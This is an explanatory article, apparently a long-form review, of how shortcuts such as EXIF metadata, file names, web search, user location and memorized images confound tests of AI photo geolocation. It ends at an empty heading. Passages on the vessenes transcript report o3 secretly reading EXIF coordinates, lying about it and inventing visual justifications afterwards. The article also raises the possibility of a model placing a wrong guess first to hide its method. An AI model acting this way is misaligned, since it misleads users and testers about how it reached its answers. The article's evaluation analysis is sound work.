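# Metadata, web search and memorized images in tests of AI photo geolocation

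## How a model can locate a photo without reading the scene

Photo geolocation means finding the place a photo shows, either as coordinates or as the name of a town or street. Journalists do it to verify pictures, and players of the online game GeoGuessr do it for sport. General-purpose AI models can now do it from a single uploaded image. Testers usually evaluate them with photos whose locations the testers already know. In August 2026, the magazine Popular Science gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a London street photo without metadata, and all three named the Strand, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz.

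A right answer of this kind may come from visual inference, which means working out a location from what the picture shows and general knowledge of the world. It may also come from a shortcut, meaning any other route to the right location. The London file has no metadata, so the model can't have read coordinates from it. But the model could still have searched the web for the name of a shopfront, used a hint about the user's whereabouts, or been trained on a copy of the photo. A tester who wants to measure visual inference has to rule out each of these shortcuts separately.

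### Scoring a guess

Many tests borrow their scoring from GeoGuessr, which the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013. The game drops a player into a scene from Google Street View, Google's collection of street-level panoramas, and the player marks a spot on a map. Each guess earns a GeoGuessr score of 0 to 5,000 points, which falls exponentially with distance from the true location. The company does not publish the rule. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, recorded results from the game and worked out an approximate formula for the world map, where x is the error in kilometres:

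score(x) = 5000 · e^(−x / 1492.7)

By this formula, an error of 0.5 km earns 4,998 points and an error of 10 km earns 4,967, so a guess in the next town scores about 30 points less than one on the right street. An error of 200 km still earns 4,373 points, and an error of 2,000 km earns 1,309.

The score is similarly flat in the results for PIGEON, the geolocation model that Haas and colleagues built. In one comparison on 5,000 Street View locations, a step that refines the model's first guess raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.32% to 4.84%, but the average score rose by only nine points, from 4,522 to 4,531. This makes shortcuts harder to detect from the score, because stored coordinates or a caption found online tend to improve a guess at this scale, from the right area to the right street.

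The constant in the formula also depends on the map. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, derive it from the diagonal of the rectangle that encloses the map and get almost the same value for the world as Haas and colleagues. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) instead uses 1,805 km for the world and 615 km for China. A miss of 200 km then earns about 4,476 points on the world map and 3,612 on the Chinese one, so scores from two studies are comparable only if the maps and constants match. The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *GeoBench* also gives full marks to any guess within 25 metres, or within 0.001% of the map's size if that is more.

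The other usual measure is the median distance error, the distance from the true location within which half of the guesses fall. Haas and colleagues made it their main metric. A few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly increase the mean, and PIGEON's mean error was 251.6 km, compared with a median of 44.35 km. But the median can miss shortcuts too. If stored coordinates reveal the locations of ten photos that the model would have placed closer than the median error anyway, those ten errors drop to almost zero but the median doesn't change. The share of guesses within 1 km would reflect the improvement.

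### Metadata and the two paths of an uploaded file

EXIF metadata is data that a camera stores in an image file, separately from the pixels. It often includes the time and GPS coordinates. Whether it can help a model locate the photo depends on how the file is processed after upload.

Normally, software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, shrinks the grid if it is too large and cuts it into small squares for the model to process. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, each square measures 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 squares. Newer Claude models shrink a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449. The grid does not include GPS tags, and the guide states that Claude does "not parse or receive any metadata" from images.

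OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* similarly states that the model "doesn't process original file names or metadata" and that the system resizes images before analysis. This statement concerns images as the model's vision component receives them and does not mention the code tool, a workspace where a model runs programs on an uploaded file.

A model with a code tool may be able to read a photo's coordinates from the file itself. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), published at the launch of o3 and o4-mini, describes how these models use tools to crop, zoom and rotate a user's pictures while working on an answer. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT. Shrinking a picture can blur a distant sign or number plate, and cropping the full-size version can recover the detail. To do this, the tool needs a copy of the file in its workspace. If that copy is the original, it includes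 any EXIF metadata, and a few lines of Python can print any coordinates stored there.

In OpenAI's *Tænke med billeder* (2025), the Danish version of the same announcement, o3 opens a photo of a notebook that has a descriptive file name, at the path /mnt/data/own_notebook.jpg. The file in another example, a maze, has a random string for a name. If a holiday photo were named after its town, the file name would reveal the location before any program had read a metadata tag.

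GPS tags may not always survive the upload. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user describes a PNG file that appeared in the chat with only the data needed to draw the picture. This is one person's observation of one file, and the missing data were provenance records, not coordinates. By contrast, in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the software developer Willison (2025) relays a user's report that o3 read EXIF tags. An app could also read the coordinates and add them to the prompt as text, in which case the model would not need a code tool.

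The usual way to keep a model from reading a photo's EXIF data is to give it a screenshot, which copies the visible picture into a new file without the camera's tags. The blog post *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* (2025) reports three photos that o3 placed in the correct latitude band, with bands two to five degrees wide. Its author gave the model only screenshots so that it could not read EXIF data "or otherwise cheat". Screenshots do not prevent the model from using web search or information the chatbot has stored about its user.

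Telling the model not to look at metadata is an even weaker safeguard. A prompt in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes the line "No metadata peeking". It also tells o3 not to reason from the user's IP address and to flag any accidental use of such hints. The instruction doesn't remove any coordinates from the file, so the tester has to trust the model to ignore them.

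### Web search

A model with web access can turn details of a picture into text queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. Given a street photo, the model might read a bakery's name on an awning and search for it. If the bakery has three branches, the model could search again with the half of a street name visible on the corner, then find the address on the bakery's website.

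Such an answer is partly visual, because the model had to find the awning, read it, perhaps in an unfamiliar script, and judge which of several signs to search for. But the location came from a web page, so a tester who credits the whole answer to visual inference overstates the model's geographical knowledge. Web search helps less with photos of open country, which may contain no text to look up.

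Reverse image search can locate a photo without any reading of the scene. The searcher submits an image, the engine returns pages with matching or similar pictures, and a caption on one of those pages may name the place. This makes published photos risky material for tests of visual inference. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists from major agencies and asked for the location, date and source of each. This was a fair test of fact-checking, where the goal is to find the original, but it would measure visual inference poorly because the original caption of a press photo normally states where it was taken.

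Mao and colleagues ran their test offline, so a model could not query a map service or look up an address. They packaged the Street View panoramas with the benchmark, which let the model turn, zoom and move through the scene without any network request. The pictures also left out the road labels and address box that Street View normally displays.

In an ordinary chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to switch off the tools. But if the tester switches off the code tool along with web search, the model can no longer crop the original photo and may miss a sign it would otherwise have read, so the test can understate visual inference. Switching off only search avoids this, but the tester then has to deal with the metadata separately.

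### Account context

Account context is the information a chatbot has about its user apart from the photo: saved memories, past chats and an approximate location. OpenAI estimates the location from the user's IP address, typically to a country, state or city. Sharing a more precise location from the user's device is optional and off by default. ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a search query.

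In November 2024, Willison entered only the word "weather" into ChatGPT, which replied with the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California, Willison's own area. The user's location can also influence a guess about a photo. People take many of their pictures close to home, so a model that favours the user's region whenever a scene is ambiguous will often be right, though its answer may cite only the vegetation and the roofs.

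Turning memory off removes saved memories and past chats but leaves the IP address. Testers can change their apparent location with a VPN, which routes the connection through another place, or send the photo through a developer interface that carries no chat history. They can also use photos taken far from their own location, so that the account context points to the wrong place and a correct answer must come from another source.

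### Memorized images and place knowledge

Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures and text, much of it from the web. A memorized image is a test photo whose location the model recalls because the photo, or a near copy, was in its training data. Unlike the other shortcuts, this recall does not appear in a tool log, and using a screenshot or testing offline does not prevent it.

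Mao and colleagues took 42 of their test locations from the grand finals of GeoGuessr's 2023 and 2024 championships, which were broadcast publicly. A model trained on recordings or discussions of those finals could have learned both the scenes and their locations. To check for this, the researchers chose 80 more locations that had not come from public competition. Of the 23 models, 19 scored higher on these than on the championship locations, and the models ranked almost identically on the two sets, so Mao and colleagues saw no sign that exposure had raised the championship scores. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from memory, which would be hidden if the finals used harder locations. The 80 comparison scenes are also Street View images that anyone can find online.

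Place knowledge is familiarity with a place gained from other pictures and texts about it, and it counts as visual inference. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* discusses a photo of a made-up flag planted among rocks beside a trodden path. o3 placed it in Nepal, just north-east of the settlement of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km. One reader pointed out that Everest Base Camp lies about 3.3 km away in almost exactly that direction, and called the answer a very educated guess. To make that guess, a model needs to have learned what the trail looks like and what sort of traveller plants a flag there, but this particular photo need not have been in its training data.

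PIGEON shows how similar place knowledge and memorization of photos can be. Its last step compares a numerical summary of the photo it is given with summaries of its training pictures and returns the coordinates of the best match among the likeliest regions, so every guess is a location from its training set. This is a literal form of place knowledge when the photo is new, but if the photo was in the training set, the same procedure could return its stored location. Haas and colleagues found that 1.8% of the locations in PIGEON's live games lay within 100 metres of a training location, and argued that experienced human players would have a larger overlap.

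How well a model knows a place also varies widely. Alexander concluded from readers' trials that o3 did best at tourist spots, where many people had taken pictures, and worse on ordinary streets. A test built from photos of famous trails and beaches can therefore produce excellent results even when the model can't use any shortcuts, but those results will not hold for photos of a suburb.

Two kinds of test photo guard against memorized images. Unpublished photos have never been online, so a model cannot have learned them from the web. Post-cutoff photos first appeared after the model's training data ends. Both protections are temporary, because unpublished photos may later be published and newer models have more recent training data. When the investigative group Bellingcat repeated one of its tests, it dropped five photos because they had appeared in an earlier article, according to the Global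 Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

### Which control closes which route

No single precaution covers all the routes, and some close one while leaving a close relative open.

| Shortcut | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF metadata and telling file names | Screenshot under a neutral file name | Web search, account context and memorized images; captions or map labels caught in the screenshot |
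| Text queries and reverse image search | Tools off | Account context and memorized images; metadata that the app adds to the prompt. The model may also lose the ability to crop |
| Reverse image search for the photo itself | Unpublished photo | Text queries built from signs; other people's pictures of the same place; EXIF metadata; account context |
| Saved memories and past chats | Memory off | Approximate location from the IP address; all routes unrelated to the account |
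| Memorized image | Unpublished photo | The same routes as for reverse image search; the protection ends when someone publishes the photo |
| Memorized image | Post-cutoff photo | Web search, which can find the photo online; EXIF metadata; account context; training data of later models |

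## Simon Willison's photo of El Granada: metadata, chat memory and the user's location

On 26 April 2025, Willison uploaded a photo to ChatGPT and asked o3 to guess where it was taken. Willison had taken it from an outside table at a bar near home in El Granada, a small town just north of Half Moon Bay on the California coast. It shows part of a road, a cream-coloured house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles, orange flowers and hills under a grey sky. Willison thought this was a fairly hard test because the photo had so few identifying features.

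The blog post about this trial led to a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*. Other users described their own trials and questioned Willison's few controls. He had turned off ChatGPT's memory because he had found that o3 otherwise drew on earlier conversations, but he had left the EXIF metadata in the file. He explained in the discussion that he had not thought it necessary to remove the metadata because earlier experiments had ruled out that o3 was using it.

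### What o3 did with the file

o3 worked on the photo for 6 minutes and 48 seconds. Its reasoning transcript begins with an odd mistake: it states that the model can't see images and will "rely on the metadata", and it gives the resolution as 1024 by 768. It then describes the house, the fence and the poppies, and suggests Cambria or Morro Bay, two towns on California's Central Coast. To check the state, o3 wrote Python code to enlarge a licence plate. One of the first commands printed the size of the image, which was 3,456 by 4,608 pixels.

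So the code tool had the full-size picture, about 16 megapixels. The figure of 1024 by 768 may be the size of the reduced copy that went to the model's vision component, since turned upright it has the same proportions as the full picture and is exactly 4.5 times smaller in each direction. The figure could also be made up, since 1024 by 768 is a very common image size. One crop from the full-size file covered 900 by 800 pixels around the licence plate, an area that would measure only 200 by 178 pixels in a copy 768 pixels wide. o3 judged from this crop that the plate was Californian.

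Uploading a photo may remove its EXIF tags, so the tool could have had the full-size picture without them. The shared transcript doesn't show whether o3 read any tags, because ChatGPT's sharing feature left out most of the Python. Willison also said in a later comment that o3 seemed able to run some code without displaying it.

Willison suspected that cropping helped but found 25 separate crops "a little performative". In the Hacker News discussion, the user thegeomaster argued that o3 mostly used its tools to confirm what the older GPT-4o would have guessed immediately. Another user, wongarsu, found the two models comparable on most pictures but said that o3 placed one photo to within about 500 metres when GPT-4o could identify only the country. Wongarsu doesn't mention removing the metadata, so o3's code tool could have produced that improvement either by enlarging details or by reading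 the metadata tags.

o3's final answer for Willison's photo was a café patio in Cambria. It added that its next guess would be "Half Moon Bay–El Granada further north". Willison put the error of the first guess at about 200 miles, though the distance in a straight line is nearer 155 miles, or 250 km. By the approximate GeoGuessr formula that Haas and colleagues worked out, Cambria would earn about 4,230 points out of 5,000 and the second guess nearly all of them.

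PhilipTheBucket, a forum user who criticized the post, compared this kind of answer to the cold reading of fake psychics, who offer several guesses and let the listener remember the best one. The criticism is fair about the scoring, because Willison called the second guess "spot on" and a GeoGuessr player gets only one. o3's first guess had the right state and roughly the right coast, but the wrong town.

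### Would a model with the coordinates have guessed Cambria?

Willison argued that o3 can't have looked at the EXIF data, because then it wouldn't have guessed Cambria first. This is a good argument that o3 didn't use exact coordinates. A Hacker News user, hughes, objected that a model that was cheating might deliberately put a slightly wrong place first to look more plausible. That is possible, but o3 would then have been hiding the answer as well as the method. In the cases where other users described o3 using metadata, it didn't put a wrong place first.

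The argument is weaker against vaguer information, such as a time zone. The user martinald removed the latitude and longitude from a photo but left the time, and o3 wrote a program to extract the time-zone offset and used it to narrow down the location. Each one-hour offset covers, on average, 15 degrees of longitude. Cambria and El Granada are in the same time zone, so a model that had read the offset could still have chosen the wrong town.

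In a similar case, from the photographers' forum thread *The threat model for "posting photos online" changed*, a member uploaded a dark winter scene from Minnesota with no location data. ChatGPT guessed the town of Baudette, which is in the right part of the state but 175 miles from where the photo was taken. The member realized afterwards that the file still contained the time zone. ChatGPT had cited the trees and the weather, which may have been enough, but nobody repeated the test without the time zone.

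The user's rough location was the more serious problem for Willison's argument. In an update to the post, Willison reported that o3 had "a loose model" of where its user was, presumably to support local web searches, and had placed Willison in Half Moon Bay. Turning off memory had not removed this information. The reasoning summary on Willison's screen did not mention the location, but Willison accepted in the discussion that o3 might well have used it.

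Half Moon Bay is also the first half of o3's second guess. The clues in the answer only partly explain its inclusion. One clue links the cottages to the beach towns between Santa Cruz and Pismo Beach, but Half Moon Bay is north of that stretch. Another, the shape of the hills, fits the Santa Cruz Mountains, which do extend that far north. If o3 had relied mainly on the user's location, it would probably have put Half Moon Bay first. But the order of the guesses can't rule out a weaker influence, which could have raised Half Moon Bay above a dozen similar towns and still left Cambria first.

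### The same photo with and without the user's location

Willison gave the photo to other models too, and thegeomaster tried it from an account in Europe. Their results allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Information about the user | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 in ChatGPT | Memory off, rough location available | Cambria, then Half Moon Bay–El Granada |
| Gemini app | Current location, El Granada | An answer that openly started from El Granada |
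| Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API | No location from the app | A restaurant patio in Cayucos |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | A small to mid-sized Californian coastal town |
| GPT-4o, tried by thegeomaster | User in a small European country | Carmel-by-the-Sea, then Half Moon Bay |

The two Gemini results show most clearly how account context can affect an answer. In the app, Gemini's answer included the words "Given that my current location context is El Granada". Willison then sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the developer API, without the app's information about the user, and Gemini confidently named The Hidden Kitchen, a restaurant in Cayucos. Willison doesn't say which Gemini model the app used, so the location may not have been the only difference. Cayucos is a short way down the coast from Cambria, which suggests that the scene looks like that part of California and that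 o3's first guess came from the picture.

thegeomaster's result is the best evidence that the picture could also lead to Half Moon Bay. A location in Europe gave GPT-4o no reason to favour that town, yet it came second here as well. It was a single run of a different model, however, and by then Willison's post, with the answer in it, was online for a search to find.

To check whether o3 was relying on the user's location, Willison tried screenshots of two photos taken thousands of miles away, one in rural Madagascar and one in urban Buenos Aires. He said o3 gave "convincing answers" for both, but his post doesn't report how far the guesses were from the actual locations. Neither EXIF data nor a user location in California can explain these answers. Web search could still explain them, and a Hacker News user, AstroBen, thought the places looked well known.

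The user kavith reported a slightly larger trial in the same discussion, with photos from Cork, London, Ho Chi Minh City, Bangalore and Chennai. After kavith removed the EXIF data, the model placed three of the photos exactly and missed by 3 km in Cork and 10 km in Chennai. Knowing the user's rough location could have helped the model with one or two of these cities at most.

### The transcript that vessenes shared

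vessenes, another user in that discussion, had a documented case of o3 reading metadata. vessenes linked to a chat in which o3 had extracted the EXIF data from a photo and, in vessenes's words, "wasn't ashamed" when vessenes complained about cheating. Willison added the case to the blog post, with the details that o3 had used a Python package for reading EXIF tags and had lied about it, though the step was visible in the transcript.

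Users in the discussion cite this case more than once, so it can look like several cases. When asked for an example of o3 reading EXIF data and inventing visual reasons afterwards, the user AIPedant linked to the same chat as vessenes. A third user, pinkorchid, pointed to an earlier Hacker News comment with a similar warning. AIPedant also recalled a photo from Suriname for which o3 cited traffic on the left. People in Suriname do drive on the left, but the photo showed no traffic. AIPedant had seen this example on Twitter and had no link to it.

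According to AIPedant, the answer in vessenes's chat cited an angle of light that matched mid-February at about 47° north. This can't have come from the light alone. The height of the sun at noon depends on both the latitude and the date:

noon height = 90° − latitude + declination

The sun's declination is the latitude at which it is directly overhead. In mid-February this is about −13°, so the noon sun at 47° north is 30° above the horizon. The sun reaches the same height there in late October, and at about 37° north on the shortest day of the year. Someone who knows the date and time might therefore estimate the latitude from shadows, but can't determine the date from them as well. Even *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* assumes in its explanation that the model also has a compass direction. The EXIF data would have given o3 both the date and the latitude directly.

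Here the code exposed the shortcut and the written answer concealed it. That makes the transcript more useful than the answer for checking a single trial, provided that it includes all the code, which Willison's did not. (How far a model's explanation of its guess can be trusted in general is a separate question.)

The model may also read the tags without needing them. The user matthewdgreen watched o3 reason for three minutes about plants, the colour of a fence and photos of the surroundings, and then realized that the exact coordinates were still in the file. Sam Patterson, a competitive GeoGuessr player who posts as SamPatt, gave o3 a Street View screenshot of the same spot and concluded from the response that o3 probably hadn't needed the EXIF data. Patterson also put false coordinates in some files in a test that Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, called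 much more thorough than the El Granada trial.

### Past chats and photos from home

Patterson also had a clear example of account context. o3 named the exact trailhead in a photo that Patterson had taken locally, and when asked how, it mentioned that Patterson lived nearby. Willison warned in the discussion that the model writes such an explanation as new text to fit the conversation so far. So o3's answer doesn't prove that it used the location, and a denial wouldn't have ruled it out. Patterson also tried old holiday photos from Europe, Central America and the United States, and rated o3's guesses as at least as good as a professional player's.

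Another Hacker News user tested ChatGPT's memory by giving it the same photo of a river with the feature off and then on. With memory off, ChatGPT suggested the northeastern United States, perhaps New England or the Mid-Atlantic, and named four possible rivers, including the Merrimack and the Susquehanna. With memory on, it suggested the Merrimack or the Concord, in Massachusetts or southern New Hampshire. The photo was from southern New Hampshire, and the user was certain that ChatGPT had drawn on past chats. That is quite likely, but the Merrimack was in both answers, and a model's guesses can vary between runs with the same settings. Several runs with each setting would have been much stronger evidence.

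Earlier tests can also become part of the account context available to a model. One user gave o4-mini a GeoGuessr scene that another model had already located in an earlier chat. The user found that o4-mini's reasoning mentioned the previous successful guess of Accra, Ghana, as a reason to start there. Comparing two models from one account can therefore pass the first model's answer to the second. Similarly, in the photographers' thread, the member with the Minnesota scene uploaded a second photo from about two miles away, found that ChatGPT "already knew where I was from the first", and got a closer guess.

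Using a screenshot doesn't prevent chat memory or the user's location from influencing the answer. The user bilbo0s gave the model a screenshot of a photo from Wisconsin and was impressed that it identified "the trailer park nearest me", but the user's rough location could have helped it guess.

Knowing the user's location doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. thegeomaster found that neither GPT-4o nor o3 could identify most places in the small country where thegeomaster lived. A later photo in the photographers' thread, from the airport in Duluth, Minnesota, produced a guess of Stuttgart, Germany.

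### Other testers' precautions

File names caused trouble in a benchmark of AI geolocation that Patterson had worked on the year before. The first results looked far too good, with even weak open-source models placing difficult scenes from small images. The team then discovered that its software was putting each location into the file name. The clue was that models of very different quality were all doing well, which a tester with only one model would miss.

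File names can reach a model in ordinary chats too. When one tester gave o3 a phone photo of mountains near Reno, it used the time stamp in the file name to date the picture to the afternoon of 31 December 2021. In *Guessing Locations (poorly) With AI*, a post on an open-education forum, the user cogdog advised others to upload screenshots and to keep place names out of the file name. In cogdog's own tests, ChatGPT could not place a bridge near Baltimore, and it suggested the Caribbean for a university building in Adelaide. When told that the building was in Australia, it chose Fremantle. Google's reverse image search found the Adelaide photo almost at once, because cogdog had published it years before, but ChatGPT neither recalled its location nor found it by search.

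The Hacker News user pwg pointed out that screenshots also reduce the picture to the size of the screen, while programs such as ExifTool can delete the metadata and keep every pixel. Willison's photo, shown upright on a screen 1,440 pixels high, would lose more than 90% of its pixels. A distant licence plate might then be illegible no matter how often the model cropped the image. Another user, golol, replied that people know screenshots work and don't have to trust a tool they may not understand.

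Some testers tried to use the prompt to counter the effect of account context. The version of the "No metadata peeking" prompt in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also states that none of the pictures show the user's hometown. This gives the model a reason to disregard the user's location, which simply forbidding its use would not. It also gives the model a small hint by ruling out one area.

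One commenter thought that only a fresh guest session through a VPN could prove anything. That would remove all account context, but OpenAI offered o3 only to paying subscribers at the time, so the tester would have had to buy a second subscription on a new account.

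## Sam Patterson's match against o3: false coordinates and web search

On 28 April 2025, two days after Willison's trial, Sam Patterson published a test with tighter controls. Patterson and o3 each guessed the locations of five Street View scenes, and o3 won 23,179 to 22,054, out of a possible 25,000 points. It guessed the right country every time and twice came within a few hundred metres, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, which reprinted parts of Patterson's post.

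Patterson had removed the EXIF metadata from the files and turned off ChatGPT's memory, which addressed two weaknesses of casual trials. The scenes included Austria, Ireland and Colombia, so knowing roughly where Patterson lived could have helped o3 in one or two rounds at most. But Patterson left web access on, as he stated in the post's notes on method, and most of the later debate was about that setting.

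### A narrow win over a strong amateur

Willison gave Patterson's rating as 1,188, just short of GeoGuessr's top division. Patterson put professional players at about 1,900 to 2,000. If these ratings work like Elo in chess, a player at 1,188 would beat one at 1,900 about once in 60 games. Patterson could name the country immediately in about 95% of rounds, but sometimes had no idea which part of Russia or Brazil a scene showed.

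o3 made the closer guess in only two of the five rounds, one of them in Colombia. Patterson was closer in the other three but lost on total points, because o3 gained more in its two good rounds than it lost elsewhere. o3's average of 4,636 points is what a constant error of about 113 km would earn, and Patterson's 4,411 corresponds to about 187 km. Two of o3's guesses cost it almost nothing, so the other three must have cost about 1,820 points between them, as much as three misses of roughly 190 km. That is a mixture of street-level guesses and guesses that were only roughly right.

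The conditions also differed in ways unrelated to search. Patterson could look at a map while placing a guess, whereas o3 had to state coordinates without one. But o3 often took more than four minutes, while Patterson usually took less than two.

Mao and colleagues later tested newer models on 42 championship rounds. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. Moving through the scene uses up the model's limited number of steps, and when the researchers prevented it from moving, its average rose to 4,646. These scores aren't directly comparable with Patterson's, because the scenes were different and the human average uses the better of two guesses. They do suggest that o3's win over a Master-level player was weak evidence of how it would have done against a champion.

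Patterson's skill was also partly specific to the game. In a post from 26 April, Willison (2025) described Patterson's flashcards, with hundreds of entries on road lines, power poles, bollards and number plates. Players also learn faults in Street View itself, such as the rifts its software left in the sky over parts of Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. These faults don't appear in holiday photos, so success at GeoGuessr, by a person or a model, may overstate skill with ordinary photos.

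### What the Bangkok coordinates tested

Many readers of Willison's earlier post had suspected that o3 read the coordinates and invented visual reasons afterwards. One Hacker News user had suggested checking this with false EXIF data. Patterson ran this test by putting wrong GPS coordinates into image files and, according to Willison, reminded o3 that it could use Python to read the tags.

For one scene, o3 reported that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo". It suggested that someone had faked the metadata, or that the device used to take the screenshot had stored an old position. Patterson found that o3 still located the scenes correctly and concluded that its performance came from visual reasoning and web search, not from hidden metadata.

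The conclusion about metadata is sound for these images. The only coordinates in the files were wrong, so o3 did not simply copy the GPS tags and must have based its accurate guesses on something else.

Patterson's result doesn't show that o3 would ignore true coordinates. A model could read the tags every time, compare them with the scene and use them whenever the two agree. Such a model would reject Bangkok for a hillside in the Andes, as o3 did, and would accept correct coordinates for the same hillside. In the chat that vessenes shared, o3 did read a photo's real EXIF data, which is consistent with Patterson's result.

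The Bangkok coordinates were also easy to recognize as false, because Bangkok is nearly on the opposite side of the world from the Andes and looks nothing like them. A harder test would have used coordinates in a similar valley 50 km away. If o3 had then guessed closer to the false point than it did for the same picture without coordinates, that would have shown that the tags influenced it. Another test would be to add the true coordinates to scenes that o3 places badly and see whether its guesses improve.

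In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran a test of this finer kind, with sentences instead of GPS tags. They showed five models street photos from 109 sites in 30 cities and added a true but imprecise hint, "I took this photo near X", where X was between 0.5 and 6 km away. They divided each error by the distance to X. At sites that the models mostly couldn't identify without help, the median ratio was 1.00, so the typical answer was about as far from the true location as X was. At more recognizable sites, the ratio fell to between 0.24 and 0.69.

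The models also named the hinted place more often when they couldn't recognize the scene, in 29.6% of answers compared with 18.6% when they could. o3 was not among the five models tested, and a model may treat GPS tags differently from a user's remark. But if metadata has a similar effect, it would matter most for a photo of a featureless field or a blank wall, and least for one with many clues, such as the Andean coffee farm in Patterson's example.

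Zhang and Wang also asked the models whether a photo had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. The false claims named places between 150 metres and 6 km away. No model was good at telling true claims from false ones at this tolerance, and when models accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases. Zhang and Wang also used photos from the wrong continent, but only to check that the models were using the picture at all. The Bangkok test is more like that check than the main task.

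A model that detects a false GPS tag may still be misled by false clues in the picture itself. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) describes 5,111 groups of images in which researchers changed the text in a scene, for example to make it point to another place. With the misleading text, the median distance error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of the guesses that the researchers could map were within 50 km of the false target.

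### The taxi firm in Austria

o3 visibly searched the web in two of the five rounds. In the Austrian scene it read the web address of a taxi firm on the rear window of a car and looked the firm up. Taxi Linder turned out to be based in Dornbirn, a town in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state. Patterson accepted that this search had probably been "meaningful", because the website named the town.

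The other search, in Ireland, seemed less important. According to Patterson, the search terms showed that o3 had already identified the road. The query is better evidence of this than o3's own account of its reasoning would be, because a model writes a query before it sees the results. However, a road name in the query could have come from an earlier search that the transcript didn't show.

The taxi search needed some judgement as well as a lookup, because a taxi can be a long way from its firm's address. One commenter warned that lettering and number plates on long-distance lorries are very unreliable clues. But the name of the town still came from a web page rather than from the scene.

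The search also broke the game's rules. GeoGuessr's *Community Rules* define cheating to include "using Google or other external sources of information as assistance during play". The company's help page *Can I use Google or other help to improve my performance*, last changed in June 2026, also bans AI tools and looking up road signs or landmarks. In the post, Patterson called using Google "technically cheating" but was unsure whether a player could visit a website seen in the scene. The words "external sources" seem to cover that too, and Patterson agreed that it went against the spirit of the game.

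### How much search would have had to add

The margin was 1,125 points, and the approximate score formula shows how large an error search must have corrected to account for it. Suppose that search helped in only one round and that o3's guess in that round was perfect. Without search, o3 would have had to score 3,875 there to lose its lead:

error = −1492.7 × ln(3875 / 5000) ≈ 380 km

If search helped in several rounds, it could have corrected a smaller error in each.

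| Rounds in which search helped equally | Points added per round | Smallest error without search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,125 | 380 km |
| 2 | 563 | 178 km |
| 3 | 375 | 116 km |
| 5 | 225 | 69 km |

These are minimums, because if o3's actual guesses missed the target, its guesses without search would have had to be even further off to lose the same number of points.

In the Austrian round, the web address alone narrowed the location, because it ended in .at, the country code for Austria. A good player would know that without looking it up. If the scene was in Dornbirn, a guess in the middle of Austria would have missed by about 330 km and lost o3 about 990 points, but o3 would still have narrowly won the match. With a guess of Salzburg, about 250 km away, it would have lost about 770 points. With a guess of Vienna, about 500 km away, it would have lost about 1,420 points and the match.

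So the taxi firm's address could have decided the result only if o3 would otherwise have guessed the far east of the country or another country. It could have mattered much more to the claim that o3 guessed within a few hundred metres, because a guess in the next town scores almost the same as one on the right street.

Search can also make a guess worse. A Hacker News user tried o3 on a photo of a beach known for its natural pools, taken at high tide, when few people post pictures of it. o3 identified the vegetation and the state correctly, but then turned to more popular places elsewhere. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues gave 13 models web search and found that it helped some and hurt others.

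### The rerun without search

Patterson answered the objection by rerunning the Austrian and Irish rounds with search off. The new guesses were nearly identical to the old ones, and Patterson added their coordinates to the post. In the Austrian scene, o3 now identified the town from the mountain behind it. That took knowledge of the place, which suggests that the taxi had only confirmed what o3 could work out anyway.

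The rerun is the best evidence in the test because it directly tested o3's guesses without web search. The new guesses hardly moved, but at least one would have had to move by well over 100 km for search in these two rounds to explain the margin.

Patterson didn't repeat the other three rounds because o3 had not appeared to search in them. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI shows users only part of the model's reasoning, so the lack of visible searches is weak evidence that o3 didn't search. This matters for Colombia, where o3 beat Patterson, because the country is large enough for a guess to be 380 km off and still fall inside it. There is no sign of a hidden search in that round, but repeating all five rounds would have settled the matter and required only three more chats.

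A rerun also has to start in a new chat with memory off, so that the model can't reuse its first answer. Repeating each round only once isn't enough to measure how much o3's guesses vary between runs. Turning off search also doesn't rule out that o3 saw these Street View images in training.

The small number of rounds weakens the claim that o3 beat a Master-level player more than the claim that it can locate photos. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke ran o3 on 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons and two other public collections. With a plain prompt, its median error was 83 km, but it was off by more than 500 km on 24 photos, about one in eight. An error of that size loses over 1,420 points, more than the margin by which Patterson lost.

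At that rate, any five photos have a nearly even chance of including at least one such miss. The exact odds may differ for Street View scenes, which could be easier or harder than Goedecke's photos, but a 1,125-point margin over five rounds could easily be reversed in a second match. Patterson based his view that o3 was at least comparable to a top Master-level player on about 20 rounds of testing in all. Those rounds are stronger evidence than the match alone, but they are still a small sample for ranking two players who are close in skill.

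### Whether search belongs to the skill

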